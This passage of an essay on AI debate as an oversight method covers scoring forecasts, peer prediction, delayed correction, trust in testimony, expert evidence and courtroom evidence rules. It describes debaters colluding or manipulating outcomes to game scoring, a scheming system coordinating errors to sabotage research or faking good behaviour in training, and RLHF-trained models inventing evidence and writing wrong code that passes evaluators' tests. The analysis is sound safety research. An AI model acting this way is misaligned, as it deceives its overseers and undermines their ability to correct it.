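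A debate supplies the rival that these tests need, and a zero-sum reward gives both sides a reason to disagree openly. But the main results assume that one of the two knows the true probabilities, and neither does if each has read only half of the evidence. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) lets the tester declare the comparison inconclusive, which seems the right option in that case.

If neither forecaster knows anything, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison offers no protection. A stricter form of cross-calibration does better, since at most one uninformed forecaster can pass it, except in a small set of cases. However, it also fails some real experts. Its protection against uninformed forecasters holds only if they cannot coordinate their random choices. If they can, Feinberg and Stewart note, "false experts could act as one and manipulate the test". Debaters in training are often copies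 of the same model, so they might coordinate without communicating.

The tests also need a long record. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras et al., 2019) describes a contract that only informed experts accept and that works with a single data point. But it relies on each expert being uncertain about what its rivals know, and copies of one model have little such uncertainty.

### Training language models on resolved questions

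Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions whose answers are already known. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent that searches for information, keeps a notebook and forecasts the same question on several dates. Its reward is a forecasting score plus a smaller reward for using the right format. The paper proves that maximising a strictly proper score is the same as minimising the sum of two gaps: the information the agent failed to gather, and the difference between its stated probability and what its information supports.

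An invented example shows how the gaps add up under the Brier score, where lower is better. A news report gives an event either a 90 or a 30 per cent chance, and the two are equally likely. An agent that reads the report and repeats its figure can expect a score of 0.15. An agent that skips the report should answer 60 per cent, for an expected score of 0.24. If it answers 80 per cent instead, it can expect 0.28. That is 0.13 worse than the agent that read the report, with 0.09 due to not reading and 0.04 due to overstating. The size of each fault can't be worked out from the score alone, so training has to correct both through one number.

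The choice among proper scoring rules may matter too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five rewards using the same model, data, optimiser and number of training steps (200). It also drops a common penalty for straying from the original model, which would trade forecast quality against staying close to the old behaviour. Each reward got one training run in the main comparison, so some of the differences could come from the random starting conditions.

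The answers to questions about past events may leak. The outcome may have been in the model's training data, or its search tool may return an article written after the event. Leaks make a model look better than it is. They do more harm in training, because the model earns the best score by assigning 99 per cent to a leaked answer. It learns to make near-certain forecasts, and will still make them on questions whose answers have not leaked.

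Asking a model to ignore what it knows does not fix this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which models told to forget everything after a certain date did not behave like models that had never learned it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews papers that claim a model has beaten top forecasters on old questions and treats them as weak proof, partly because many report leaks. Forecasting companies still depend on old questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give their systems snapshots of past data and rerun the same question with different instructions, which human forecasters cannot do without remembering their earlier attempts.

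### How good are AI forecasters now?

The safest comparison uses questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI models new rounds of such questions. According to Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. The models' forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

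In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched its own benchmark in February. Its professional forecasters were still ahead, and it expected AI to pass them by mid-2027.

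Both estimates now look slow. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems placed second and fifth.

The test of whether Cassi AI's system was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means only that it found no statistically significant difference, not that the two were equally accurate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with human performance from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the Institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Telling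 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says AI is now close to human performance but calls the tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

The most important objection for debate is that entrants could score well on the market questions by copying the current market price, which they are given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A good score earned by copying would be weak evidence of what an entrant knows, and a disputed leaf claim in a debate usually has no market price to copy.

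### Claims that never resolve

If a city chooses a new coating for a bridge, nobody will find out how long the old paint would have lasted there. Forecasts of a choice's consequences are directly relevant to policy, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists them among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did much worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") than on ordinary ones.

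Answers to conditional questions can also mislead. Suppose engineers use the new coating only on bridges with sound steel. Then "if a bridge gets the new coating, it will probably last" can be true, and score well, even if the coating does nothing.

Scoring forecasts only for the option that somebody chooses also gives a debater a reason to argue against any option that might test its claims. Suppose a debater thinks the coating is 70 per cent likely to last, and the city will use it only if the debater says at least 60 per cent. If the debater answers honestly, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it says 50 per cent, the city refuses the coating, the claim never resolves, and the debater receives no penalty.

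When the outcome shows only whether the chosen option was right, the usual remedy is to make some of the choices at random. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a scheme for such cases, for example sending a message to one of several departments. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus that option's probability if the choice was right, and the negative of that probability if it was wrong. On average this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score would if every outcome were visible. However, the model sometimes has to pick options to which it gives a low probability, which is acceptable when an office is routing a message but too dangerous when a city is building a bridge.

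A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only when the forecaster has no influence over the event. Some forecasts prevent what they predict. If Bob warns that the coating will peel in its fifteenth winter and the city repaints in the fourteenth year, the coating never peels and his forecast looks wrong. Other forecasts make themselves true. Suppose customers believe a debater so completely that a bank fails with whatever probability p the debater announces. Every forecast is then accurate, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0 or 1. The debater scores equally well by announcing that the bank is safe or by announcing that it will fail, which makes it fail, and scores worse by announcing any probability in between.

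Other claims resolve too late to be useful. The city has to choose a coating now, and the model that made the twenty-year forecast will be long out of use when the answer arrives. Developers could instead rely on the model's record on shorter forecasts, but accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it is still an open question whether models that do well on short-term, precise questions would also do well on vague ones decades away. A debater might also learn which claims will resolve during training and be careful only about those.

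Some long-range forecasts may never be resolved. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7 per cent chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. This was partly because the country does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to confirm a fall.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If the truth never becomes known, developers can score a claim against what somebody else says. Economists call one family of such methods peer prediction. Suppose two inspectors, Alice and Carol, each look at a girder that is as likely to be sound as rusty, and each independently gets it right 80 per cent of the time. If Alice sees rust, the chance that Carol also sees it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. If Alice sees sound steel, the chance that Carol sees rust is 32 per cent. The developers turn Alice's report into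 the matching forecast, a 68 or 32 per cent chance that Carol reports rust, and use the Brier score to compare it with Carol's actual report.

If Carol reports honestly, Alice does best to report honestly too, because her expected penalty is 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for a false one. The reasoning is the same as before, with Carol's report used in place of the outcome.

But suppose Alice and Carol agree to say "sound" every time. Alice's report then counts as a 68 per cent forecast that Carol will say "sound". Carol always does, so the penalty is only 0.10. They earn more than honest inspectors without inspecting any girders.

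A better version rewards the two inspectors for how often they agree about the same girder, minus how often they agree about different girders. Honest inspectors agree 68 per cent of the time about the same girder and 50 per cent about different ones, so they score 0.18. Inspectors who always say "sound" agree every time in both cases and score nothing. But inspectors who say "sound" for even-numbered girders and "rusty" for odd ones agree every time about the same girder and half the time about different ones, so they score 0.50. Two people would have to conspire to do this, but two copies of a model might do it because they respond to the same irrelevant detail in the same way.

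Self-resolving prediction markets apply the idea to a sequence of traders. Each trader sees the earlier forecasts and adds their own, the market closes at a random moment, and everyone is scored against the last forecast. If later traders have their own information and combine it honestly with the earlier forecasts, the last forecast is the best available, and earlier traders score well by forecasting honestly. But if everyone expects the last forecast to be 90 per cent, they score best by forecasting 90 per cent, whatever they believe. Polymarket's token vote had a similar weakness, because bettors profited by predicting how the voters would vote.

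Some language models are already trained with rewards for agreement. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several recent methods that train without correct answers, including one that rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers. This can help if the model is right more often than not. But when a claim is about the outside world and no copy of the model can check it, the majority answer is a shared guess, and training makes the model more confident in it.

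Developers can lower the risk by checking a random share of the claims against the facts, at the testing rates worked out earlier for experiments. This works only for claims that someone can eventually check.

### When late correction is good enough

All this scoring comes after somebody has acted on the claim, so whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm the system can do before the correction arrives. Buhl and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their safety case. In their sketch, developers keep training the system while it is in use. They judge every answer and action by debate and retrain the model after every k of them. If the system starts to behave differently than it did in training, the next update should correct it.

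Rewarding or punishing a claim once the facts come in works only if the setting is "low-stakes", a term from Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from a single bad decision, and k the number of decisions between updates. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a region paints 50 bridges a year and a bad coating costs $10 million a bridge. If the outcome shows after six weeks, the region has painted about six bridges and can lose about $60 million. If it shows after twenty years, the region has painted 1,000 and can lose $10 billion.

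With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always does what its developers intend, grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T,

leaving out a constant factor. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as T grows. But no system can lose more than ρ × T in any case, so the bound is only informative once T is larger than k². With a delay of six bridges that takes 36 decisions, and with a delay of 1,000 it takes a million. If the training signal is itself wrong on a fraction ε′ of decisions, Buhl and colleagues add a term, ρ × ε′ × T, that late correction never removes.

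The developers treat each remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it, and argue that sabotaging a piece of research would take several bad actions. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 actions in a run, sabotage that needs five bad actions would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time if errors were independent. A scheming system would try to make its errors coincide, which is one reason the developers reset its data centre after every run. The research paper that leaves the data centre gets a stricter check, because a single false paper could do a lot of damage. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper n times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.

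This argument fails when a single error can be catastrophic. A low error rate then no longer limits the harm, and retraining to keep the rate down comes too late if the first mistake is the catastrophic one. A system could also behave well during training and wait for a chance to cause a catastrophe. To rule this out, Buhl and colleagues need direct evidence that the system is not pretending, and they say their ideas for getting it are far from certain.

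One of those ideas is to correct the system before it acts, by having it propose many actions and judging them all first. Delayed verification can't supply those judgements, because actions not yet taken have no outcomes to score. The judge has to rely on the arguments, any tests someone can run in time, and what knowledgeable people say.

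## How should an overseer weigh claims that rest on someone's word?

Most of what a human judge knows about the world came from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own beliefs for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, since there are too many and some would take years of training. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for statements accepted on the speaker's word. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that testimony may be the only way to acquire knowledge as broad as people think they have, but they disagree about how and when a hearer can learn from it.

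Testimony in a debate is either the debaters' own word about facts that the judge cannot see, or their reports of what other people have said or written, such as the chemist's statement that the formula of the bridge coating has not changed. A judge can often learn more about the chemist's reliability than about which debater to believe.

### Trust by default

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. They trust others because experience has shown that most people tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught lying. Hearers should therefore be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, have a stake in what they claim, hesitate, or insist too forcefully, and should want more evidence for stranger events.

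Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thinks he reasoned well. Suppose the prince gives frost a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a traveller would report it 99 per cent of the time if it were real and 1 per cent if it were not. After one report, the prince should be only about 1 per cent sure. After reports from two travellers who have never met, he should be about 50 per cent sure, and after three, 99 per cent. Like the traveller, an AI system that knows much more than its judge will sometimes make a true claim that the judge has good reason to doubt.

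Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* explains that in Reid's account this trust is unlimited in children, who learn to restrain it as they grow up. On this view, a hearer may accept a report unless there is reason to doubt it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two objections that C. A. J. Coady made to Hume's position in 1992. The first is that, to confirm that Alice tells the truth, a hearer may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly about Bill, and so on, either endlessly or until the questions lead back to Alice. The second is that nobody has time to check enough statements about history, medicine and biology to establish that testimony is reliable in general.

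Hume's side can answer that a hearer only needs reasons to trust this particular speaker on this particular subject. Someone who has often visited a friend and found the new puppy there has checked the friend's reports about puppies without asking anyone else. But this requirement seems too strict for a tourist who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel, since the tourist knows almost nothing about the stranger. Reid's side has the opposite problem, since trusting speakers by default seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger. Some philosophers combine the two views, requiring the hearer to have modest reasons for trust and the speaker to be reliable in fact.

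Reid's argument does not carry over well to AI debaters. It relies on a natural disposition to tell the truth, whereas training in debate gives a system whatever dispositions win debates. Developers may also train the system to be honest, but they then need evidence that the training worked. Default trust also cannot settle a disagreement. Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a hearer entitled to believe each of two speakers cannot believe both when they contradict each other.

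### Experts who rely on experts

Hardwig argues that for much of science, no single expert has seen all the evidence, so a judge cannot get past testimony by finding one. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different regions then divided up the analysis, measured 300,000 interesting events and identified 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

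The 99 authors also depended on people outside the team. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. Scientists rarely repeat another team's experiment unless it is important and something about it looks suspicious. Hardwig thinks most footnotes are appeals to authority.

He concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of deciding for themselves. If the experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the layperson has to suspend belief or choose on a non-rational basis. This is a serious problem for debate, where the judge always faces two better-informed parties who disagree. He allows exceptions only when there is reason to distrust the expert, for instance because the expert has a stake in the answer or is lying. Experts need such reasons less when arguing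 with each other, because they can test each other's arguments.

Goldman thinks that a layperson who cannot understand an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than another's. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts, assessing the issue and assessing the people, and calls the first extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them an advantage. Debate is meant to make the first way work by having the experts reduce the issue to something a layperson can assess. When the last claim in a debate is an external one, the judge has to assess the people instead.

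### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
4. evidence of interests and biases;
5. the experts' past track records.

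He had human experts in mind. With two AI debaters, it matters whether they are copies of the same model, as they often are in training. Copies have the same credentials and record, and each gains by winning, so the judge can directly distinguish them only by their arguments.

Goldman divides the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, which only an expert can assess, and exoteric ones, which the novice can check. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so a novice can rarely accept a conclusion by following the argument. But if one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He thinks quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

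This inference changes when the debaters are copies of one model. Neither knows more than the other, so a better performance cannot show greater expertise. It can show that one side was easier to defend, which is what the designers of debate want the judge to learn. But the side that is easier to defend before a particular judge may be false.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes an informal experiment in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science and could point only to short pieces of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. A layperson who was present misunderstood the question and so believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert did not know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a second debate, the experimenters solved this problem by letting a judge ask questions throughout, which a judge who reads only the finished transcript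 cannot do.

### More convincing without being more correct

A judge can rely on how well someone argues only if good arguments tend to accompany true claims, and training can weaken that connection. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a language model for answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly.

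The team trained one model to answer questions about long texts from QuALITY and another to write programs. People then assessed output from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the text, an answer and an argument for it. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The study took 150 hours of human work.

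The team used two reward models for QuALITY. One learned from judgements people made in the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues, and the other from votes on a public website where users compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements from the debate experiments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
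| QuALITY, votes from the public website | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. When the reward came from the judgements in the debate experiments, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two possible answers.

Approval from such an evaluator is therefore weak evidence. Suppose half of all answers are right, and evaluators approve 80 per cent of the right ones, a figure invented for this example. If they also approve 41 per cent of the wrong answers, an approved answer has a 66 per cent chance of being right. If they approve 65 per cent of the wrong answers, that chance is only 55 per cent.

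Asking more evaluators could even make the overall judgement less accurate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote improves judgements that are slightly better than chance and worsens those that are slightly worse. If eleven independent evaluators each had a 58.5 per cent chance of error on every question, their majority would be wrong about 72 per cent of the time.

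Wen and colleagues asked evaluators what had misled them. The QuALITY models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some of its programs were wrong but passed every test an evaluator wrote. The reward explains much of this last result, because the team gave the model full marks for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

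Nobody asked the models to deceive. The team also tested them with a detector that reads a model's internal signals. The detector had almost perfectly identified models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here. This suggests that success in catching planted faults is weak evidence that a detector will catch faults that arise on their own.

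The study had no opposing debater to expose an invented quotation, so it does not show that debate would fail in the same way. Its models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and its evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ for today's systems and judges with more time. But an overseer should not assume a model is accurate because evaluators liked its past answers.

### When agreement counts

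If the arguments leave the judge undecided, the judge can ask what others think, but Goldman shows that the number of people who agree can mean very little. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the thousandth follower adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The same is true when several people repeat a rumour from one source.

Let H be a claim, and X and Y two sources that both assert it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H by

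[P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) / P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)],

where the vertical bar means "given". If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it follows X 40 per cent of the time, provided that the figure is the same whether H is true or false. For Y to count, it must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

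In the bridge dispute, suppose that Alice cites trade articles to support the claim that the formula has not changed. The judge starts at even odds. A writer who checks the formula reports "unchanged" 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, so each independent check that supports the claim multiplies the odds by 4.

| What the judge has heard | Odds that the formula is unchanged | Probability |
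|---|---|---|
| One article that checked | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three articles that checked independently | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One article that checked and two that copied it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One article that checked and nine that each had a 90 per cent chance of copying it, and otherwise checked | About 7 to 1 | 88% |
| Nine articles with one origin in favour, and two independent checks against | 1 to 4 | 20% |

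In the last row, a judge who simply counted articles would multiply the odds by 4 nine times and divide them by 4 twice, getting 16,384 to 1 for the claim when the evidence is 4 to 1 against it. In the row above, even partial copying removes most of the value of agreement. Nine extra articles that usually copy raise the odds by a factor of less than 2 in total, whereas one independent check raises them by a factor of 4.

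Y's agreement can add evidence for a claim even when Y got it from X. Goldman notes that Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. If Y agrees with 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that hearers may assume experts are independent of one another until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third expert. A large group that follows a few leaders can therefore carry less weight than a smaller group whose members check things for themselves. For example, Goldman would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

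His objection is even stronger for copies of one language model, because they share training data. But in a debate, the opponent has a reason to trace where the agreement came from. Bob gains if he can show that Alice's nine articles repeat one press release, and a judge who knows no chemistry can check this by comparing the wording and dates. In Goldman's terms, Bob has replaced an esoteric question about the coating with an exoteric one about the articles.

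### Credentials and interests

Credentials have the same weakness as agreement. Goldman treats a degree or an accreditation as a report that established experts approve of someone's methods and basic beliefs. A whole profession can therefore award credentials to people whose expertise is doubtful, and he cites a critique of mental health professionals on these grounds. For an AI model, the equivalent is a benchmark score or an evaluation by its developer. When the debaters are copies of the same model, the judge can use this evidence to decide how far to rely on the model in general, but not to choose between the debaters.

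Credentials and interests are more useful for assessing the people a debater cites. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Suppose both groups studied equally good drugs, the non-profit studies were always right, and the companies' few unfavourable conclusions were right too. Then 38 in every 100 company studies should have been unfavourable but only 5 were, so 33 of the 95 favourable conclusions, about 35 per cent, were wrong. The true figure could be much lower, because companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

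A witness with an interest in the outcome can still give useful evidence. Suppose the manufacturer's chemist would certainly say "unchanged" if the formula were the same, and would also say so 60 per cent of the time if it had changed. A judge who starts at even odds should be 62.5 per cent sure the formula is unchanged after hearing that statement. If the chemist admits that the formula has changed, the judge can be almost certain that it has, because the admission goes against the chemist's interest.

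Bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates its findings to outsiders to protect its funding. Other members of the field would confirm the exaggeration. A debater trained on that field's papers might sincerely repeat it, and so might the opponent. Neither would then dispute the claim, so it would never become a leaf.

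### Track records

Goldman thinks a person's past success may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. Novices can use this evidence without already knowing the answers, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001, for example, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who finds that the same person keeps getting such predictions right can infer that the person has some special knowledge, without learning what it is.

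A right answer is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands probably didn't guess, and neither did engineers who land a spacecraft on the Moon. Once a novice has identified a few real experts in this way, those experts can vouch for others and train them. This also gives an answer to Coady's worry about circularity, because the chain of vouching ends in facts that the novice saw.

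Goldman admits that a juror cannot research the records of two rival expert witnesses. The overseers of an AI model are better placed, because they can ask it thousands of questions whose answers they already know. They can use the results to estimate how often the model knows a given kind of fact, though not to determine which of two copies is lying. If the model is right about the contents of old industrial reports only half the time, the judge should not expect either copy to know what the report on the coating contains.

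A model's track record covers only the kinds of question it was tested on. A model that is reliable about published chemistry may be unreliable about unpublished archives. Overseers also have to score the answers by whether they are correct, not by whether hurried readers approve of them. In each of Wen and colleagues' cases, a record based on approval would have improved even though the answers barely did.

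### What a citation passes on

Many AI systems attach sources to their answers, which lets an overseer check a claim without taking the system's word for it. The overseer still needs to know whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, whether those words support the claim, and whether the source is right. Software can easily check the first two. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' debates would have caught the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues found, but not the favourable quotations picked from a text that supports the other answer overall.

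A fabricated study, like the caffeine trial with invented exam scores, would pass the software's checks. Hardwig observes that discovering a fraudulent researcher horrifies other scientists partly because it reminds them how much of their own work relies on results they have not verified. If a journal retracts a study, the judge should also withdraw whatever weight the study gave to later papers that used its results. The quotation will still match the old copy, so somebody has to tell the judge about the retraction, and an opponent who knows about it has a strong incentive to do so.

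Someone could also write pages purely so that AI systems will find and cite them. Suppose the manufacturer publishes nine web pages under different names, all stating that the formula is unchanged. The manufacturer would have published those pages whether or not the formula had changed, so they should not change the odds. A debater that counted them as nine independent checks would wrongly multiply the odds by 4 nine times, to about 262,000 to 1. For any source, the judge has to ask how likely it is that the same text would exist if the claim were false.

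Bob can raise that question, but the judge also has to be willing to act on the answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a judge with a strong confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and refuse to hear why they are wrong. A debater's best strategy would then be to exploit the bias. The paper suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it. It proposes looking for people who are as exceptional at judging as superforecasters are at forecasting, and training others, since brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more.

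## How do courts decide factual disputes that judges and juries cannot verify?

Judges and jurors often have to settle factual disputes they cannot check, such as whether a drug caused a birth defect or why a bridge failed. Each side brings an expert, the experts disagree, and people with no training in the field choose between them. Irving and colleagues noted the resemblance to AI debate in 2018 and suggested that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help people design debates.

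AI debate differs from a trial in some ways. A lawyer has to argue for the client, however weak the case, whereas a debater may choose which answer to defend. A party at trial can also lose on one point and still win the case. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's case, however many arguments the opponent gave, because this lets a debate follow one line of argument. They admit that judges may find this rule unnatural. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

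Courts have several devices for handling such disputes, and each has a rough counterpart in debate.

| In court | Nearest counterpart in debate |
|---|---|
| The trial judge keeps unreliable expert evidence from the jury | A program marks which quotations are genuine |
| A lawyer questions the other side's witness | A debater questions a copy of its opponent |
| Each side hires an expert | Two copies of one model take opposite sides |
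| The court appoints an expert of its own | The judge consults an oracle |
| The experts testify together after listing what they agree on | The debaters concede points until one disputed claim remains |
| A witness who lies under oath can go to prison | A debater whose lie comes to light loses reward |
| A party that has to prove its case loses if it fails to | A debater can win by showing that nobody can tell |

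### Keeping unreliable evidence from the jury

In the United States, a jury hears expert evidence only if the trial judge admits it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit an early lie-detector test because the method was not generally accepted in its field. Many courts adopted general acceptance as their standard. Judges who use it don't have to assess the science themselves, but it excludes good new methods and admits bad ones that a whole field accepts.

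The Supreme Court dropped the Frye test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. Federal judges now have to assess the method themselves. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) lists four criteria from the decision:

1. whether the method relies on a testable hypothesis;
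2. whether it has gone through peer review;
3. whether it has a known or potential error rate;
4. whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

None of the four is compulsory, and a judge may consider others. The judge is supposed to look only at the method and leave the conclusion to the jury.

As with the corrosion test, people who cannot check the conclusion can use the error rate to decide how far a result should change their minds. Suppose a laboratory reports that a chip of paint from the bridge matches the old coating, which the jury had thought 20 per cent likely, and that its method never misses a true match. The jury should now be 96 per cent sure if the method wrongly reports a match for one in 100 samples that don't match, but only 56 per cent sure if it does so for one in five. If an expert testifies only that the two samples match, the jury cannot tell these cases apart.

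Federal judges have not always done this screening. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the requirements for expert testimony. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts and litigants had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first. The rule makers therefore amended Rule 702, effective December 2023. According to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, the party offering the expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets every requirement.

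Forensic science gave the reformers another reason to act. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, credits the PCAST report, a critical report by the US president's scientific advisers. One supporter of reform asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note with reliability standards for forensic evidence. The committee's policy did not allow that, because a note may only explain a change in the text. According to the note published with the amendment, quoted by JD Supra, forensic experts should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective and so could be wrong.

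Debate has few such filters. The quotation checker in the experiments by Khan and colleagues confirmed only that a text contained the quoted words. Developers could add something closer to the Daubert criteria by letting a debater rely on a laboratory, database or witness only if that source has a measured error rate. They could estimate the rate once, from questions with known answers, and use it in thousands of debates. The judge still wouldn't know whether a particular claim from the source was right, but would know how much weight to give it.

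A filter also keeps out true evidence. A judge who weighs everything correctly does better on average with more evidence, even if it is weak. A filter helps only if the judge would otherwise give weak evidence too much weight, as some AI judges do. In the experiment with the fictional continents, the larger judge was wrong more often when it could ask an unreliable oracle one or two questions than when it could ask none.

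### Evidence that a machine produced

Rule 702 covers an AI system's output when an expert relies on it, but not when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented in court by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit.

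The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Machine output that a party offers without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

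National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice thought the rule so broad that courts might have to apply it to location data and surveillance footage, which they admit routinely. Other critics feared that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Department of Justice argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover such evidence. Civil and criminal litigators replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

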